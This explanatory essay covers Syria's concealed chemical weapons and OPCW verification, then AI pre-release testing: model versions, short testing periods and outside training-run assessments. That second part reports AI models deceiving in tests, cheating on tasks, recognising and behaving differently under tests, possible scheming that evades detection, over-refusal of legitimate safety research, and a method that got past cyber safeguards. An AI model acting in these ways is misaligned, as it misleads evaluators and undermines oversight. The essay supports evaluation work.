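Whatever else it was hiding, the Syrian government did give up a great deal. Kimball reports that the international operation removed and disposed of 1,308 metric tons of chemical agents. The chemicals left Syria in 2014, and other countries have since destroyed all of them, according to the OPCW's monthly report of May 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

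Kimball says Syria gave up the "vast majority" of its arsenal. That is plausible, but nobody can calculate the share without knowing how much Syria held back. UNSCOM could eventually compare Iraq's declared and undeclared weapons item by item, but the OPCW still cannot do this for Syria.

Syria still had undeclared bombs and rockets in 2023, when the OPCW verified that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared (UN News, *Syria*, 2025).

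### How the Declaration Assessment Team worked

From 2014, a group of OPCW specialists called the Declaration Assessment Team examined the gaps in Syria's account. The team compared the declaration with documents, interviews with Syrian officials, and samples from Syrian sites. When these did not match, it recorded an "outstanding issue" and asked the government to explain. It then checked the explanation against the same evidence, which often led to further questions.

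Syria denied ever having made chemical weapons at one disputed site. According to Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020), the OPCW concluded in 2020, partly from samples, that Syria had made nerve agents there, put them into weapons, or both. The samples mattered for the same reason as the wipes from North Korea's glove boxes, since traces of a nerve agent are hard to explain at a site that supposedly never handled one.

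The OPCW did not name the site publicly. Al-Bab, a website on Arab affairs, pointed to two disputed sites that the journalist Colum Lynch had described after seeing a confidential report by the team. One was an underground facility on the outskirts of Damascus.

Syria often responded to the team's discoveries by changing its declaration. It had done so 17 times by September 2021, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The OPCW counts only seven of the 26 outstanding issues it has reported since 2014 as resolved, so many of the changes evidently left the underlying questions open.

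Syria's amendments came after investigators had found something, and that timing suggests concealment more than the amendments themselves do. Honest states also correct their declarations, and a government in the middle of a civil war could lose track of some of its stock. But a government that had only made mistakes should have discovered some of them before the investigators did. Admitting only what inspectors already know is what Hussein Kamel advised Iraq's nuclear scientists to do in 1991.

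The team could show that Syria's account was wrong, but it could not search the country for whatever was missing. Any member state could have demanded a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but none did. OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias later spoke of "11 years of obstruction by the former regime" (*Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)*, 2025).

Some evidence also disappeared in ways that outsiders found hard to judge. In July 2021, Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit al-Nasiriyah 1 a month earlier. Syria had declared the underground site as a former production facility, and an issue concerning it was still outstanding. By September the OPCW had sent three letters about it. An air strike can destroy evidence as thoroughly as a government can, and it gives the government an explanation for anything inspectors can no longer find.

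### Sarin attacks after the declared stock had gone

The best evidence that Syria's declaration was false came from attacks on its own people. In March 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country, aircraft attacked the town of Lataminah, north of Hama, on three days. OPCW member states created the Investigation and Identification Team in 2018 to establish who was responsible for chemical attacks. In April 2020, the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of the Lataminah attacks and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* describes this finding and what followed in detail.

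The use of sarin is stronger evidence of an incomplete declaration than the use of chlorine. Chlorine has many ordinary uses, such as treating water, so a government can own it legally and breaks the convention only by using it as a weapon. Sarin has hardly any peaceful use. If the air force dropped sarin in 2017, Syria had either kept some back in 2013 or made more later, without declaring it.

Lataminah was one of several chemical attacks. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and that someone used chlorine in Douma in April 2018. The United States responded to both attacks with air strikes. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) notes that the OPCW believes Islamic State also used chemical weapons during the war, so investigators could not assume that the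 government was behind every attack.

L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports that Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that the government had used chemical weapons. If they were right, the sarin would not be evidence about Syria's declaration. But the denials did not explain the samples from the disputed production site, because those samples were unrelated to any attack.

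On 9 July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

1. Declare where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used in Lataminah.
2. Declare all the chemical weapons and related facilities it still had.
3. Resolve every outstanding issue about its original declaration.

Syria did none of them. On 21 April 2021, the convention's members suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office in the OPCW. The Oman Observer reported that 87 countries voted in favour and 15 against, including Syria, Russia, China and Iran, while 34 abstained. The OPCW had never taken this step against a member.

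The suspension was a mild penalty, which L'Orient Today calls largely symbolic. Syria remained a member, could still attend meetings and submit documents, and had the same duties as before. The suspension did not make the government more cooperative. Five months later, Al-Bab found that Syria was obstructing inspectors on more fronts. In November 2023, member states also voted to limit exports of chemicals to Syria, but the Syrian foreign ministry rejected the decision, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Damascus 'Rejects' Watchdog Vote Curbing Chemical Exports to Syria*.

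### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa overthrew Assad in December 2024. Arias visited Damascus two months later, and the new authorities accepted all the OPCW's investigations, including the one into who carried out the attacks. Inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025. That June, a new Office of Special Missions took over the work of the Declaration Assessment Team.

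The OPCW had 26 declared locations to visit, and it had information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved in chemical weapons work. Some press accounts have confused these figures. Kimball describes the 26 as newly revealed, but the OPCW's reports show that Syria had declared them.

The OPCW reported in January 2026 that, by the 23rd, inspectors had visited four declared and 15 suspected locations, taken ten samples and collected more than 6,000 documents. The authorities also handed over 34 sealed boxes of papers in mid-January and three more in March. By April they had supplied more than 50,000 pages of documents. Under Assad, inspectors had depended on the records the government chose to show them.

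In August 2025, inspectors sampled the contents of decaying buried barrels. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. Four more samples that inspectors took in January contained a second agent.

Progress was slow even though Syria was cooperating. When the OPCW asked to interview 23 people, mostly former staff of the weapons programme, the authorities could make only 11 available. In November 2025, inspectors visited six suspected sites, found no relevant documents, and asked for any that others might have removed. The army began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a location in the Aleppo area. In March 2026, OPCW staff had to leave Syria because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and did not resume their visits until May.

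If 75 cylinders had disappeared under Assad, most outsiders would have assumed that the government had hidden them. Looting and disorder are more plausible explanations now, though the army has not yet established what happened. The new government's difficulties show that missing items and unavailable witnesses are weak evidence of concealment by themselves.

The most important discovery came in early May 2026, when a team visited several high-priority undeclared locations in central Syria and near the northern coast. It found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *OPCW Finds Undeclared Chemical Weapons in Syria* (Statement, 2026) gives a figure of more than 70 rockets and bombs, but the OPCW has said only "dozens".

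Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council on 4 June that some of the rockets were of the same type as those used in Ghouta in 2013. This directly linked weapons missing from Syria's declaration to the attack that had led the country to join the convention.

Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The first complaint has a reasonable basis. The new government had controlled the country for 17 months before the discovery, its teams had scouted some suspected sites without OPCW inspectors, and it had good reason to expose its predecessor. The OPCW recognised the risk and asked the authorities to record every movement of material and every visit they made without its inspectors.

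This weakness casts more doubt on who was responsible for particular weapons than on whether the weapons existed. It is much more likely that Assad's government left the evidence behind than that the new authorities planted it. To plant it, they would have had to obtain dozens of chemical munitions, bury barrels of chemical agents and forge tens of thousands of pages that matched what inspectors had suspected for years.

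### From discovery to destruction

Syria formally amended its declaration on 15 June 2026. It added production facilities, storage sites, empty munitions and a nerve agent precursor, according to Rudaw's report of the summary Nakamitsu later gave the Security Council. This amendment also followed a discovery by inspectors, but the government that submitted it had let them in to search.

On 9 July, exactly six years after the ultimatum to Assad, the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus. It also approved a plan to verify the destruction of weapons at Al-Qutayfah and arrangements to monitor storage facilities there and in Homs.

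The 2021 decision allowed Syria to regain its rights only after it completed all three measures from 2020, which it had not done. Ten days before the vote, 19 of the 26 outstanding issues remained open. In November 2025, member states had made an exception to the 2021 condition by letting the Executive Council take Syria's progress into account, and said that this set no precedent.

The states that restored Syria's vote had good reasons. The government that had lied was gone, and withholding the vote until every question was answered would have punished its successor for gaps it might never be able to fill. However, the decision rewarded cooperation and did not certify that the declaration was complete. Someone who read only the headline could easily think that Syria had been found to have declared everything.

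In August, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Nakamitsu said this was the first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor as director-general, confirmed the figure at the convention's annual conference on 24 November and spoke of "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Two days later, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, Shatta reported for the Syrian state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

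### How well did inspectors read the false declaration?

Inspectors seldom learn whether their suspicions were right, because the government they suspect usually keeps control of the evidence. In Syria, a new government opened the sites, so we can compare what the OPCW suspected under Assad with what it found later.

| Suspicion under Assad | Evidence by November 2026 | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
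| The declaration was incomplete | Syria added facilities, munitions, chemicals and storage sites | How much is still missing |
| Syria had undeclared munitions | Inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets | The total number |
| Syria had undeclared chemical agents, possibly in large quantities | Samples from buried barrels contained two agents, and Syria declared another precursor | How much agent it kept, and how much survives |
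| Syria had made nerve agents or filled weapons at a site where it denied doing so | Syria declared additional production facilities | Whether the disputed site was one of them |

The inspectors had concluded from samples and inconsistencies that Syria was hiding part of its programme, and they were right on that main point. Nothing found since 2024 suggests that Assad's declaration was complete.

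It is less clear whether they were right about the scale. The OPCW described the unresolved issues as involving large quantities of "potentially undeclared and/or unverified" agents and munitions. That wording covers weapons Syria still had, but also weapons it might have used up or destroyed without being able to prove it, as happened with most of Iraq's missing weapons. The finds made public in Syria so far, which include many empty munitions, are smaller than a reader of the OPCW's warnings might have expected, but inspectors have not finished looking.

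The accuracy of the OPCW's list of suspected locations is also hard to judge. By January 2026, the evidence suggested that Syria should have declared at least two of the places the OPCW had visited. If both were among the 15 suspected locations, and the rest of the list were similar, Syria should have declared about 13% of the locations on it. By May, the number had risen to at least four, out of more than 20 visits. The OPCW had not yet assessed the sites where it had just found munitions.

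The true share could be higher or lower than these figures, because inspectors did not choose the sites at random, laboratories were still analysing samples, and someone may have removed weapons from sites that now show no sign of them. The OPCW says only that it based its list on "information available" to it, so it is also unclear how many of the locations it already suspected while Assad was in power.

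Iraq and Syria both left gaps in their accounts that they could not explain, and both obstructed inspectors. Yet American searchers found no stockpiles in Iraq after 2003, while the OPCW found undeclared munitions in Syria. The most useful difference between the cases was the evidence about sarin. Investigators concluded that Syria had used sarin, which it claimed it no longer had, and nobody had comparable evidence about Iraq after 1995. An unexplained gap shows that a declaration may be incomplete, but showing that the missing weapons probably still exist takes further evidence, such as the use of a weapon the government claims it no longer has.

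Inspectors were also much better at noticing that something was missing than at finding it. The OPCW had strong evidence of concealment by 2020 at the latest, but it did not reach the bombs and rockets until six years later, after Assad's government had fallen. Detection in Syria therefore happened in two steps, whereas in the model it was a single event that brought an immediate penalty.

### What is still unverified

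The OPCW has not yet confirmed that Syria's amended declaration is accurate and complete. On 29 June 2026, two weeks after the amendment, 19 issues were still open. By May, inspectors had visited only a small share of the suspected locations, and they had tens of thousands of pages to register and analyse. Experts warned in June that more weapons might be buried or vulnerable to theft, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

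After Assad fell, Israel bombed sites where it believed chemical weapons remained, to keep them out of the hands of radicals. The strikes may have destroyed weapons, but they probably also destroyed evidence of how many there had been, so some questions may never have an answer. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect Syria ever to produce a fully accurate declaration, partly because of the strikes.

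Inspectors can confirm the destruction of 42 bombs by watching it, but they cannot observe what happened at a site bombed or emptied before they arrived. They had the same difficulty with the weapons that Iraq blew up in 1991.

### What the partial declaration gained and cost

Joining the convention probably saved Assad's government from American air strikes in 2013, but a complete declaration would have prevented them just as well. Hiding part of its programme let the government keep that part and go on using sarin.

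It also gained time. The convention came into force for Syria in October 2013, and the OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's rights until seven and a half years later. Assad held power for another three and a half years. His survival depended on much else, including Russia's military support, so it would be wrong to credit the false declaration.

The penalties for hiding weapons are harder to separate from the penalties for using them. The United States struck Syria after chemical attacks, not after amendments to its declaration. Abdulghany likewise stresses that the suspension arose from the Lataminah attacks rather than a technical dispute over missing documents, although the OPCW cited both the attacks and the incomplete declaration. Between 2014 and 2020, the OPCW repeatedly reported that it could not accept the declaration as accurate and complete, but these findings alone led to no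 formal penalty.

If Assad's forces had hidden the same weapons and never used them, the government might have faced little more than further questions. This suggests that the convention did little to deter hiding. It may have made hidden weapons less valuable, since every sarin attack was also evidence of a false declaration, but the risk of exposure did not stop the attacks in 2017.

By joining the treaty, the government did take a real loss at the start, giving up 1,308 tons of chemicals and its declared production plants. An honest government would have given up more. Still, this loss is the best argument for having accepted an imperfect deal. If Syria had refused to join, air strikes could have punished the government but could hardly have removed so much from the country.

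Many of the later consequences have fallen on other people. Civilians died in attacks with weapons that should no longer have existed. Assad's successors inherited the suspension, the limits on chemical imports and the duty to find and destroy what he had hidden. By April 2026, governments had paid or pledged more than €112 million to two OPCW funds for its work in Syria, and Arias estimated that the organisation would need another €12.3 million in 2027. The new authorities have arrested 18 former military and technical officials linked to the programme, and said in September that they were preparing the first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons.

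## Which AI model testers receive, and for how long

A weapons plant usually changes little in the month after an inspection, but an AI model may change within days of a test, and its developer may already have many versions of it. Developers generally choose which version outside testers get and how long they have it. Either choice can lower the detection probability, whether or not the developer intends it to.

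Most public information about these choices comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The developers themselves therefore disclosed many of the shortcomings described here.

### Why the version matters

The later stages of training make a model more useful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Testers may receive an early checkpoint, the version meant for release, or a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests. The public uses the released model with added filters that block some requests and answers.

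These versions can behave very differently. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the model's system card, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found deceptive actions in roughly 4% of its test runs with the safety-trained version and 28% with the helpful-only one. Apollo designed the tests to provoke deception, so neither figure describes everyday use.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, also tested both versions of GPT-5. In its longer tests, the safety-trained version refused every request, so the results showed almost nothing about its ability. The helpful-only version did substantially better than experienced people on several of the same tasks.

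Even so, a helpful-only version does not always show a model's full ability. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, one helpful-only version scored 42.9% and the safety-trained version of the same model scored 53.7%, although refusals were rare or absent in tests of this kind. The two versions were dated 13 July and 26 July, so they may have differed in other ways too.

Test results also depend on whether testers get the model with its filters. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, persistent expert testers could get the model itself to give forbidden help with biology. OpenAI reports that its filter recognised the serious cases and that the final system blocked all those OpenAI had verified. Testing the model alone would therefore have overstated what an ordinary user could get from it. But testers learn little from the whole system about what a thief could do with a stolen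 copy of the model, which would have no filters.

Testers therefore often need more than one version. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company gave biology and cybersecurity testers models both with and without safeguards to let them examine the underlying abilities.

### How a system changes after the test

In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. The institute found no instance of this.

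The institute also found that the checkpoint mentioned being tested in 12.7% of runs without written reasoning, compared with 26.5% for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic later noted that the released version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested somewhat more often than the checkpoint, so the improvement was probably smaller than the institute measured.

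Anthropic's own tests showed no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour between the two versions, so the company expected that the institute would have found no sabotage in the released model either. The inference is reasonable, but unlike the institute's original finding, it depends on the developer's tests.

SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI acknowledges "differ slightly" from the model it released. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model and report any differences.

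A developer can also change a system without changing the model inside it, by altering the filters, instructions, tools or settings. This is called configuration drift. The UK institute had a problem of this kind when it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. After six hours of expert work, it found a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it was given had a configuration problem.

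OpenAI reports that the final system blocked every serious attack that other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified. But the institute, which had broken the safeguards once, never got to test the repair.

A model's settings can matter even when its safeguards stay the same. When OpenAI ran its own tests of GPT-5's dangerous abilities, it set "verbosity", which affects the length of answers, higher than its business customers could. It warned that changing this setting can change the results. The higher setting may have made the tests more cautious, since the model could write more than it could for customers.

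The simplest remedy is to repeat the tests on the released system. If that takes too long, a developer can run slow tests on an early checkpoint and quick ones on both versions. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used an earlier checkpoint to measure how much the model could help people with tasks relevant to biological weapons. It then compared that checkpoint's scores on automated tests with the released model's and concluded that the earlier version was as capable. This method works only if the quick tests would detect any change that would affect the slow tests' results.

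Testers can also leave a margin in their conclusions for later changes to a model. METR, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, judged that its main conclusions about GPT-5 would still hold if the next improvement were as large as the one from o3, OpenAI's previous model, to GPT-5. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to estimate the most OpenAI's models might be able to do in the following six months. Such a margin suits abilities that improve gradually, but it offers little protection if a developer removes a filter or a model starts behaving differently after its last round of training.

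### How long testers have had

There is no official register of testing periods. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is a useful list, but an AI model did the research and miclchen checked only some of the entries. The system cards confirm the periods for METR's work on GPT-5, the UK institute's on Opus 4.5 and SecureBio's on GPT-5.5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in the table below come from the list and are less certain.

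| Model and release | Tester | Testing period | Approximate business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | 5 |
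| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to give outside evaluators adequate time. The code describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Every period in the table is shorter than that, and the UK institute's three days with Opus 4.6 would be less than a sixth of the 20 days.

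GPT-5 came closest. According to miclchen, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. There were 20 business days between the first checkpoint and the release, but METR describes its evaluation as three weeks' work, and it is unclear whether METR still had access in the last few days before release.

These figures don't prove that anyone broke the code. The word "most" allows exceptions, and a developer might give one evaluator a short period and another a longer one. The list also includes only cases where somebody published the length of access, so it may not represent the industry.

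There is no simple trend either. METR had six days with a version of OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 before its release in February 2025, then three weeks with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said that greater access and better testing methods had made METR's evaluation of GPT-5 more meaningful than its earlier ones.

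Apollo Research decided that it could not reach a formal conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no formal assessment. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo therefore had at most eight business days before the release, and miclchen adds that it actually had less. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo thought its usual tests would reveal little about how the model behaved outside of tests. Apollo expected better experiments to take significant time to develop.

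This was more useful to outsiders than a clean report based on weak evidence would have been. Someone who knew only that Apollo had received the model before release might have assumed that the model had passed Apollo's tests.

In September 2026, the UK institute did not get to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Vetted organisations use the model for sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. Testing after release can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix them before anyone uses the model.

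Even a long test just before release may come too late for some risks. METR noted that if it had found GPT-5 dangerous, the best time to act would have passed before it received the model. By then, OpenAI could already use the model internally, and a thief could have stolen it.

### What a tester cannot do in a week

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests and try simple ways of getting around the safeguards, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model, build the software that lets a model use tools, or repeat tests that went wrong.

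Preparation helps testers a great deal when time is short. The UK institute could test Opus 4.5 for sabotage in eight days partly because it already had software for creating realistic scenarios. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach, in which a model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company and the testers watch for sabotage of safety work. Apollo, by contrast, wanted to run experiments on Opus 4.6 that did not yet exist.

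A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose that a model has a hidden problem, and a tester with suitable tests has a 5% chance of finding it on each working day. If d is the number of days of access and s is the number spent building the tests, with d at least as large as s, the detection probability is:

q = 1 − 0.95^(d − s)

If a tester has a 5% chance of finding a problem on each day of testing, and the tests are ready on the first day, the chance of finding it is 14% in three days, 26% in six and 64% in twenty. If the tests take five days to build, the chance is zero in three days, 5% in six and 54% in twenty. Adding two weeks to a short test may therefore raise the chance much more than proportionally when the tests still have to be built. The 5% daily chance is invented, and real testers probably find the easiest problems first, so the gain from extra days would eventually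 shrink.

Testers can also miss rare behaviour. Apollo ran more than 4,600 tests on GPT-5. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 runs, a tester who did 4,600 would have only a 37% chance of seeing it even once, and would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. In a million similar uses by the public, it would happen about 100 times. Anthropic makes the same general point about its own testing, since a model receives far fewer requests before release than after.

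Testers also need time to interpret their results. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. Its cheating count depended on finding and classifying each case, and the model's instructions may have affected how often it cheated.

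A short test can still find something important, as the UK institute's six-hour attack on GPT-5.5 showed. A serious problem is real however quickly testers find it, but the value of a clean result depends on how likely they were to find a problem if there was one.

### The Llama 4 ranking dispute

The best-known dispute about a developer submitting a special version of a model concerned marketing, not safety. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the answer they prefer from two unnamed chatbots. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

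Meta's announcement did mention that the score came from an experimental chat version. Meta said it often experimented with custom variants, and it denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters.

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of LMArena's data and rules. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the Llama 4 release. Developers could test several variants privately and publish only the best score, which favored companies that submitted many.

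Part of this advantage is luck. If 27 variants are equally good and chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so a developer that tests many can also learn what voters like.

LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, saying that all developers were free to submit models for testing and that it was not unfair if one chose to submit more than another. A researcher at Google DeepMind also objected that the study had overcounted his company's submissions of one model. LMArena's defence is partly reasonable, because trying several designs and releasing the best one is ordinary product development. It is weaker when the developer advertises the winning variant's score and releases something else. New votes would gradually correct a released model's lucky score, but they could not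 give users the winning variant if the developer had released a different one.

The dispute and the study show that a company can gain from choosing which version to submit, even when the test is sound. Neither shows that a developer has misled safety testers, but a developer could do the same in a safety test by trying many checkpoints privately, sending outsiders the one that looked safest and releasing another. Charnock and colleagues argue that lasting access to the same model would help, because other researchers could then repeat the tests and a developer could not report only its best runs.

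### Should outsiders assess the training run as well?

A tester who receives the exact model the developer will release may still miss something that was visible earlier. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat fairly openly, and OpenAI told METR about other misbehaviour inside the company. METR found it reassuring that this behaviour was easy to notice. If a future model showed much less of it, METR might become more worried, because training might have taught the model to avoid detection instead of making it safer. METR believes it cannot tell which has happened from ordinary testing before release.

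Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine a model's training as well as the finished model. The proposal is mainly about scheming, in which an AI pursues goals its developer did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. According to Apollo, a scheming model would escape detection in a final test only if it chose well when to misbehave and people could not understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations.

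Apollo thinks both conditions may be more likely at the end of training than in the middle. A model that had just begun to scheme might reason about it openly or misbehave clumsily. Further training could remove these visible signs but leave the underlying goal. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, but considers it likely enough to justify looking.

It describes three kinds of assessment:

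- **Checkpoint tests.** Outsiders test versions from different points in training, or send tests for the developer to run. Apollo prefers the first arrangement because the testers can follow up on surprising results.
- **Data inspections.** Outsiders examine the examples and tasks used in training and how the model responded to them. This could show whether training had rewarded the model for deception.
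- **Process reviews.** The developer records each time it noticed a problem and changed the training in response, and shares the record with outsiders.

Process reviews address a problem that resembles private testing on LMArena. A developer might see alarming reasoning, add training examples with more acceptable reasoning, and check again. Each change may be sensible, but after many rounds the developer may have selected a model whose reasoning looks harmless but that could still be harmful.

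Developers already do some of this work themselves. Anthropic compared checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and saw a large increase during training in internal signs that the model recognised alignment tests. It found no particularly concerning pattern when it repeated the comparison for Opus 4.6. These results support the idea that training histories contain useful evidence, although recognising a test is very different from scheming.

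Apollo gives three reasons for involving outsiders. First, developers have strong commercial reasons to investigate problems that make a product less useful, but weaker ones to look for scheming that users would never notice. Second, even a careful developer cannot easily convince others that it found nothing, because the evidence includes its trade secrets. An outside assessor could examine those secrets and publish only the conclusion. Third, looking for scheming probably takes some skills that building models does not, and an outside group could develop those skills once and use them at several companies. Apollo notes that this would work only if such assessments became normal practice.

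Testers may be unable to detect scheming in the finished model, so the model's training history matters. One could object that only the finished model can harm anyone, but this justifies ignoring the history only for faults that are easy to test for. For example, if an early checkpoint used racial slurs and the finished model never does, the earlier behaviour is of little concern.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Apollo suggests letting outsiders analyse training data on the developer's own computers and limiting how much they can copy. This would protect information that is valuable only in bulk, but a developer would have to rely mostly on confidentiality agreements to protect a training method that someone could describe in two sentences. Apollo therefore proposes starting with old training runs or small portions of the data. Arms control involves a similar trade-off between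 transparency and security, except that here disclosure mainly threatens the developer's commercial position.

The methods are also immature. Apollo acknowledges that nobody has yet seen the kind of scheming model it has in mind emerge in practice, so nobody knows how to test for one correctly. Outsiders can't develop good methods without access, and developers have little reason to give access until good methods exist. A model might also scheme without showing it at any stage, in which case neither kind of test would work.

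Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the idea succeeding. Its practical argument is still fairly strong, because outsiders could work while training continues and so would not necessarily delay the release. They would take up some of the developer's staff time, and a worrying result could cause a delay, but prompting such a delay is part of the assessment's purpose.

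Developers could begin by running checkpoint tests themselves, as Apollo recommends. These tests would expose few secrets, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's choice of checkpoints and its report of the results.

### Schedules, late changes and leaks

Short testing periods have ordinary explanations. Testing of the final model can't begin until that model exists, and each extra day of testing may then delay the release. Charnock and colleagues add that longer tests take up more of the developer's staff time.

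If testers start 20 business days before release, later changes to the model may mean their results no longer apply, but if they wait for the final version, they may have only a few days. Developers' own testers have the same problem, which is why Anthropic used an earlier checkpoint for its slow biological tests. This makes it more likely that outside testers' difficulties come at least partly from developers' schedules.

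Developers also worry about leaks. An unreleased model is commercially valuable, and a helpful-only version could be dangerous if misused. Charnock and colleagues think developers could reduce these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of what each tester did. If so, the risk of a leak is a better reason for controlling access than for ending it after a week.

None of these explanations makes a short test more informative. A clean report from a three-day test is weak evidence of safety, even if the developer was honest. The short period is also weak evidence of concealment, because honest developers have many reasons to set one. Suppose that 80% of honest developers and 90% of concealers would set short periods. Someone who saw a 10% chance that a developer was hiding something should then raise that estimate to only 11%.

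Refusing to help testers repeat their work after release would be more revealing. A developer in a hurry has little reason to refuse then, because the schedule no longer matters and anyone can use the model. If, for illustration, 10% of honest developers and 60% of concealers would refuse, a refusal should raise the same 10% estimate of concealment to 40%. An honest developer might still refuse to provide a helpful-only version.

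Dates would help too, because if a checkpoint was ready for weeks before outsiders received it, a late change cannot explain why they had so little time. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before the date of OpenAI's system card, so the release did not immediately cut its work short. OpenAI may have needed those weeks to consider the findings and finish the safeguards. To judge whether a developer had good reason to give testers so little time, an outsider would need to know when each checkpoint was ready, how many others the developer had considered, and why it chose the ones it sent. Internal messages could show this, but outsiders rarely see them.

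A pattern across several tests would be stronger evidence than one short test. It would be suspicious if developers gave less time to testers who had reported problems, or regularly sent versions that did better on safety tests than the released ones. The record for Anthropic and the UK institute is mixed. After the institute reported that Claude models often refused to help with legitimate safety research, Anthropic reproduced the problem and cut the refusal rate on its own test from around 60% to 14% in Opus 4.6. But the institute apparently had less time with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, and received no early access to Mythos 5.1.

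eWeek also reports that the institute had flagged unauthorised actions by an earlier model, Mythos 5, some weeks before. That order of events could suggest that Anthropic was avoiding a critical tester. But at the time only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which could explain the decision without any wish to avoid criticism. It would help to know whether American testers who had been equally critical received the model before its release.

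## What AI evaluators may examine and publish

Developers usually decide what evaluators may see and what they may publish. Even with the right version of a model and plenty of time, an evaluator can miss a problem that shows up only inside the model or in the company's own records. An evaluator who does find a problem may not be free to publish the evidence. In 2026, some developers let evaluators see much more than before but kept considerable control over what the public learned.

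### What each depth of access can reveal

Testers who can use only the public product have the least access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the product's filters can hide the model's capabilities, and that limits on the number of requests may leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics.

With "black-box" access, evaluators question a model and read its answers but cannot look inside it. They learn more if the developer removes the filters or shows them the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This can help show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused or held back. Evaluators still see only how the model answers in the situations they think to test.

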